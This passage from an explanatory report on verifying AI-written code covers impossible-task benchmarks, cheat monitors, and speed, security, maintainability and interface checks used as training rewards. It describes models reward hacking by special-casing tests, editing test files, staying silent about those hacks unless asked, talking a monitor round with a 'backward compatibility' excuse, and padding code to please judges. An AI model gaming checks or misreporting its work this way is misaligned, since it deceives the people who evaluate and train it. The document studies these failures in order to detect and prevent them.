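Impossible tasks give a clearer signal because a program can pass their tests only by contradicting the task description. In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of ImpossibleBench's software project tasks with one changed expected value in the tests, but 2.9% of the contest problems. In November 2026, Ghosh reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of such contest problems, compared with 5.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

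These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On 60 of the contest problems, adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to write code for particular tests cut its cheats from 22 to 1, so builders have to use the same prompt when they compare checkpoints. Impossible tasks also do not detect a model that looks up the published solution, because that solution fails the altered tests. They must not be used for the reward either, since rewarding a pass on them would teach the model to hack, which is how Jose and Stastny trained their hacking models.

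Unusual edits to test files are the easiest sign of cheating to detect. In the 2025 experiments, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated this way on software projects with contradictory tests. But all 55 cheats in Ghosh's main experiment were special cases in the program itself and left no edited tests, so a check on the test files would have missed them. The check can also raise false alarms. In six of Gabor and colleagues' runs, Gemini CLI deleted the test script after writing a correct solution, probably to clean up. If the grader restores the original tests before running them, edits can't change the verdict, but reviewers can still see in the edit log what the agent tried.

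A second model that reads the code can catch many of the cheats these checks miss. In Ghosh's experiment, such a judge caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, while fixed rules caught 27 of the cheats. Cheats are harder to catch in larger projects. The 2025 monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In one case, an agent justified the wrong behavior as "backward compatibility" and the monitor accepted that explanation.

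A builder can also ask the agent to report what it did. When Ghosh requested a final report, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Sonnet and Opus didn't mention it in any of their 52 cheats when no one asked. These models hadn't been trained on a reward that depended on the report, but a model that loses reward for reporting a hack may learn to leave it out.

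## Speed, security and maintainability

A program that returns the right value for every input can still be too slow to use, open to attack or hard for other developers to change. Speed, security and ease of change are non-functional properties, meaning qualities of code other than returning the right results. An assertion checks the value a program returns, not how the program computes it.

Suppose a model solves the three-lowest-numbers task correctly but writes its own sorting loop, which compares every pair of numbers. The program passes all four assertions, as would one that uses Python's built-in sort. The longest list in the assertions has seven numbers, so the loop makes 21 comparisons and finishes instantly. On a list of a million positive numbers, it would make about 500 billion comparisons, while the built-in sort would need about 20 million at most.

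### Speed and memory

A verifier can measure speed by running the program, but it needs inputs large enough for speed to matter. Chambon and colleagues found that the tests in their archive of contest problems took 0.088 seconds on average, so a random delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide which of two programs looked faster. They had a language model write programs that generate larger inputs. With those inputs, the slowest 5% of runs took at least 1.3 seconds, up from 0.145 seconds.

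They also dropped problems on which all the correct human solutions took about the same time, since timing can't rank programs there. With the new tests, 1,302 of the 2,723 problems had enough spread in running times, whereas at most 3.8% would have with the original tests.

A single timing can mislead even on an otherwise idle machine. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times as fast the second time. The cluster they set aside for timing also sped up and slowed down over days of use. Correcting for this drift raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means the programs fall in the same order in both.

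Their speed score is a program's rank among human solutions to the same problem, averaged over the tests. The score varied by about 3 percentile points when measured repeatedly, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart. A developer without a cluster can get some of the same protection against timing noise by alternating several runs of the program and the reference solution on one idle machine and comparing the medians.

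In the main experiment, published in July 2026, a program earned the full reward only if it was correct and ranked in the fastest 30% of human solutions. The table compares training on this reward with training on correctness alone. Each figure is the pass@1 on held-out problems.

| Model and reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
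| Qwen 2.5 7B, all new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, speed required | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| CWM 32B, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| CWM 32B, all new tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B, speed required | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |

The speed requirement made the programs much faster with almost no loss of correctness. Better tests alone produced only a small part of the speedup. The programs still mostly lacked the best human ideas. CWM 32B switched to a method whose running time grows more slowly with input size (a better complexity class) at a rate of 13%, compared with 22% for humans.

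Simpler speed rewards did worse. One gave correct programs a larger reward for a lower average running time. Compared with training on the same tests without the speed reward, the 7-billion-parameter model gained about one point in the fastest half and lost nearly four points of correctness. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded speed and ignored correctness, the share of correct programs fell to 0.0%. The simplest way to game a speed reward is to write a program that skips the work, since it will usually run faster than one that does the work.

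A verifier can also record a program's peak memory use. To find the three smallest of a million numbers, a program that sorts a copy of the list needs about 8 megabytes for the copy's references alone, while one that reads the list once and keeps only the three smallest so far needs almost no extra memory. Peak memory varies less between runs than time does, so it should make a steadier reward, but of the two, Chambon and colleagues used only time in training.

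### Security

Some programs work on every ordinary input but do serious harm on a hostile one. Suppose a web page accepts the list for the small task as text, and the program converts it with Python's `eval` function. The page correctly shows 37 for "[10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7]". But `eval` runs any Python expression it receives, so a visitor could send one that deletes files.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes two main ways to measure the security of generated code: static analyzers and end-to-end attacks. A static analyzer examines code without running it, so it can cover lines that no test reaches. It would flag the call to `eval`, but it would typically also flag a harmless call that only evaluates fixed text, and it cannot determine which customers may see which records. An end-to-end attack on the web page would send an expression that creates an empty file, then check whether the file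 exists. If it does, that is firm evidence of a weakness, but a program that passes may still be vulnerable to an untested attack.

The first large attack tests gave poor results. In *BaxBench*, a 2025 benchmark of web-application backends (the parts that run on a server), the best model wrote working code for 62% of tasks, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Later models did better. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, cites a published score of 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, which counts only programs that work and resist every attack.

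*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder benchmark and shows that agents still have room to improve. It contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In each task, an agent rewrites the part of a project that contained the vulnerability, at one of three scales: a few functions, whole files or a large part of the source code. The task description covers what the code must do but never mentions security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works and replay the attack.

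Across six leading agents, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of programs that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent wrote a program that did both. These rates don't apply to everyday code, because every task contains a known trap and the selection favored large projects and complicated fixes.

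In one task, an agent had to rebuild a Java service that imports files in YAML, a text format for settings and data. Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line class, tested it and fixed a bug involving damaged archives. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four attack tests, because its YAML reader let an attacker create Java objects of their choice through an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted reader and passed both sets of tests.

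Agents' success varied widely with the type of weakness. They avoided memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, in 34.3% of attempts. The rate fell to 2.4% when the program had to refuse to contact certain internal addresses, and to 0.7% when it had to withhold sensitive information. Wu and colleagues suggest that checking bounds is part of writing code well, whereas deciding what to withhold requires thinking about how people will use and attack the program.

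Part of the problem is that the prompts didn't ask for secure code. Adding one sentence that did raised the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that were both working and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%, and lowered its functional pass rate by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose by just 1.1 points. Even with the added sentence, every agent failed to produce working, secure code on more than half the tasks.

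### When the security checks are wrong

Attack tests also produce false positives and false negatives. Five security experts reviewed the existing tests for Wu and colleagues' benchmark and found that many checked the program's text rather than its behavior, so a vulnerable program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests. As a control, they pasted the lines of the real fix into each task's vulnerable code as comments and required the attack tests to reject the result. A static analyzer used as a reward would need a similar control, because training could otherwise teach a model to write whatever text passes the analyzer.

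Farinha's experiment shows the opposite error. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 *BaxBench* applications twice, once with the normal description and once with security requirements that a separate agent had picked from a manual Farinha wrote. Among working applications, the share that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number that worked fell from 26 to 21, so the number that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18.

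Six applications passed the functional tests without the requirements and failed with them. Two contained ordinary errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed for. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used the password `pass1`. Another rejected a login request because it included a field that the specification doesn't mention. One of the attack tests sent the same login request and was also refused, so this careful program got no security result.

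Farinha ran one attempt per task and judged the failures alone, so the exact counts mean little. But the conflict is real and, in training, would penalize a model for enforcing a sensible password rule. A builder can prevent this by stating such rules in the description and using realistic values in the functional tests.

### Training on attack tests

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used attack tests as a reward. They first trained Qwen 3.5 35B to imitate examples of secure coding, of planning for security risks and of writing security tests. Then they applied GRPO with these rewards:

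- -1 if the agent produces no patch
- -0.75 if the patch can't be applied
- -0.5 if it fails both the functional and the attack tests
- 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests
- 1 if it passes both

Like other partial credit, the 0.5 reward can reinforce the wrong behavior, in this case writing insecure code. If seven of eight patches fail both kinds of test and the eighth works but is open to attack, GRPO reinforces the eighth as strongly as if it were secure. Wang and colleagues' filter keeps such a group because it requires only that the rewards differ and that at least one is positive.

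The table gives the results on held-out tasks. AutoBaxBench tasks involve building new web applications, and PatchEval-Gen tasks involve adding features to existing projects. The method in the last row uses hints instead of reinforcement learning. It works much like SDPO, except that the copy of the model sees a description of the weakness instead of test feedback.

| Training | AutoBaxBench: works | AutoBaxBench: works and secure | PatchEval-Gen: works | PatchEval-Gen: works and secure |
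|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| Imitation | 47.7% | 32.2% | 62.0% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then attack-test reward | 51.0% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| Imitation, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% | 60.0% | 15.3% |

Most of the gain on AutoBaxBench came from imitation. The share of working applications that were secure measures security separately from general skill. This share was 55% before training, 68% after imitation and 67% after reinforcement learning, so the attack-test reward produced more working applications but did not raise the share that were secure.

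On PatchEval-Gen, no method changed the secure rate by more than two points. Wang and colleagues note that only about 15% of training attempts there earned the full reward, compared with about 30% on AutoBaxBench, so reinforcement learning had fewer successes to learn from. Training with hints doesn't depend on successful attempts in the same way. On 78 tasks from another benchmark, SusVibes, involving types of weakness missing from the training data, 7.7% of programs both worked and were secure before training, compared with 15.4% after training with the attack-test reward and 19.2% after training with hints.

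### Maintainability and fit

Developers have to read a program before they can change it, and a project's maintainers (the people who decide which changes go in) judge new code partly by how easy it is to read. Tools can check some of what they look for. A formatter compares the layout with the project's rules, a linter flags unused variables and similar faults, and a script can check that every public function has documentation. A reader usually has to judge whether the names make sense and whether the project already has a function that does the same job.

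METR's *Research Update* (2025) was an early attempt to measure the gap between passing tests and satisfying human reviewers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches in full, and none was ready to merge into the project.

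Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other code quality problems. One didn't implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task. This is at most weak evidence, because it rests on four patches and rough estimates.

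A larger comparison by METR (2026) gives better evidence. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they were told to ignore missing tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and would have merged only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted them all years before.

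METR divides each acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 points below the test pass rate on average (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

Besides rejecting patches for code quality, maintainers also rejected some that broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. These are ordinary false positives that better tests could catch, so the gap reflects both missing tests and problems of style and fit. It also doesn't measure what the models could do with help, because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to a review, as human developers normally can. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind current ones.

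Maintainers can't review millions of programs during training, but users of coding assistants already react to the code they get. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a model to label 535,737 exchanges between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. A reply such as "no, revert it" counts as negative, and moving on to a new request usually counts as neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. But more than half of the complaints were about code that didn't work, so the gain can't be credited to maintainability alone.

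### Appearance and use

A web page can run without errors and still have overlapping text or a button that does nothing. Suppose the small task asks for a page with a box for the numbers and a button that shows the sum. A script can enter [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7], press the button and look for 18, but it takes a person or a model that can read images to notice that the result is white text on a white background.

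The Qwen Team tried two kinds of model judge for such pages. The first uses the source code and screenshots to score the page against a rubric, a checklist written for the task. The checklists average about 26 items. Over a third of the items concern function, and the rest cover content, visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical matters.

On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905 depending on the model used as judge. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. If ties count as a third outcome, guessing would do about as well. Ranking models averages over hundreds of pages, which hides such errors. In training, each judgment helps decide which page the model should imitate, so agreement on individual comparisons matters more.

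Models also learned to exploit judges that only read the code or looked at fixed screenshots. During reinforcement learning, the models wrote longer and longer code because it raised their scores.

The second judge uses the page in a live browser. A model first plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A program carries them out and records the screen, and another model scores the recording and the code against the checklist. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than deciding each step after seeing the last one, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. But the judge can't adapt. If an unexpected pop-up covers the button, the remaining clicks may miss, and a small fault could make the whole page look broken.

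With the live-browser judge as the reward, test scores were higher and the code stayed about the same length. The Qwen Team also used this judge for filtered imitation, keeping the best of four pages for each task. The model's score on an internal test with human graders rose from 78 to 84.

### Combining the measures

A trainer who measures several properties has to combine them into one reward. A weighted sum is the obvious method, but it lets speed make up for wrong answers. The weighted sum in the example below gives equal weight to the share of the four assertions passed and to a speed score between 0 and 1. The last column instead requires correctness, so a program that fails any assertion gets -1 and one that passes all four gets its speed score.

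| Program | Tests passed | Speed score | Weighted sum | Hard requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the built-in sort | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with the slow sorting loop | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.2 |
| Returns 8 for every list | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.625 | -1 |

The program that always returns 8 gets a higher weighted sum than the slow but correct one. Giving correctness a weight of 0.8 fixes this case, since the slow program then scores 0.84 and the wrong one 0.40. This weight doesn't help when all eight samples fail every test. Their rewards then differ only in speed, so GRPO reinforces the fastest wrong program, however small the weight on speed. Under the hard requirement, all eight get -1 and the model learns nothing from them.

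Chambon and colleagues compared such rewards on the 7-billion-parameter model, using the same speed measure each time:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Some credit if correct but slow | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Sum of correctness and speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
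| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% | 13.6% |

Training on the sum lowered correctness by about ten points and still produced fewer fast, correct programs than either version of the hard requirement. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to the partial credit that the sum gives to fast but wrong code. They also tried a finely graded speed score for correct programs, like the one in the example. With that score, only 24.3% of programs were both correct and in the fastest half, probably because small timing errors changed the rewards. A simple threshold removes most of that noise.

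Hard requirements have a drawback too, because each one makes a full reward rarer. Early in these runs, 40% to 50% of the groups had equal rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Each requirement also adds false negatives. If the tests accept 95% of good programs, and checks of speed, security and style each accept 90% of them independently, only about 69% of good programs pass all four. A trainer should therefore reserve hard requirements for checks that seldom reject good code, such as well-tested functional and attack tests. A rubric judge that often disagrees with people on individual pages is safer for choosing among programs that have already passed.
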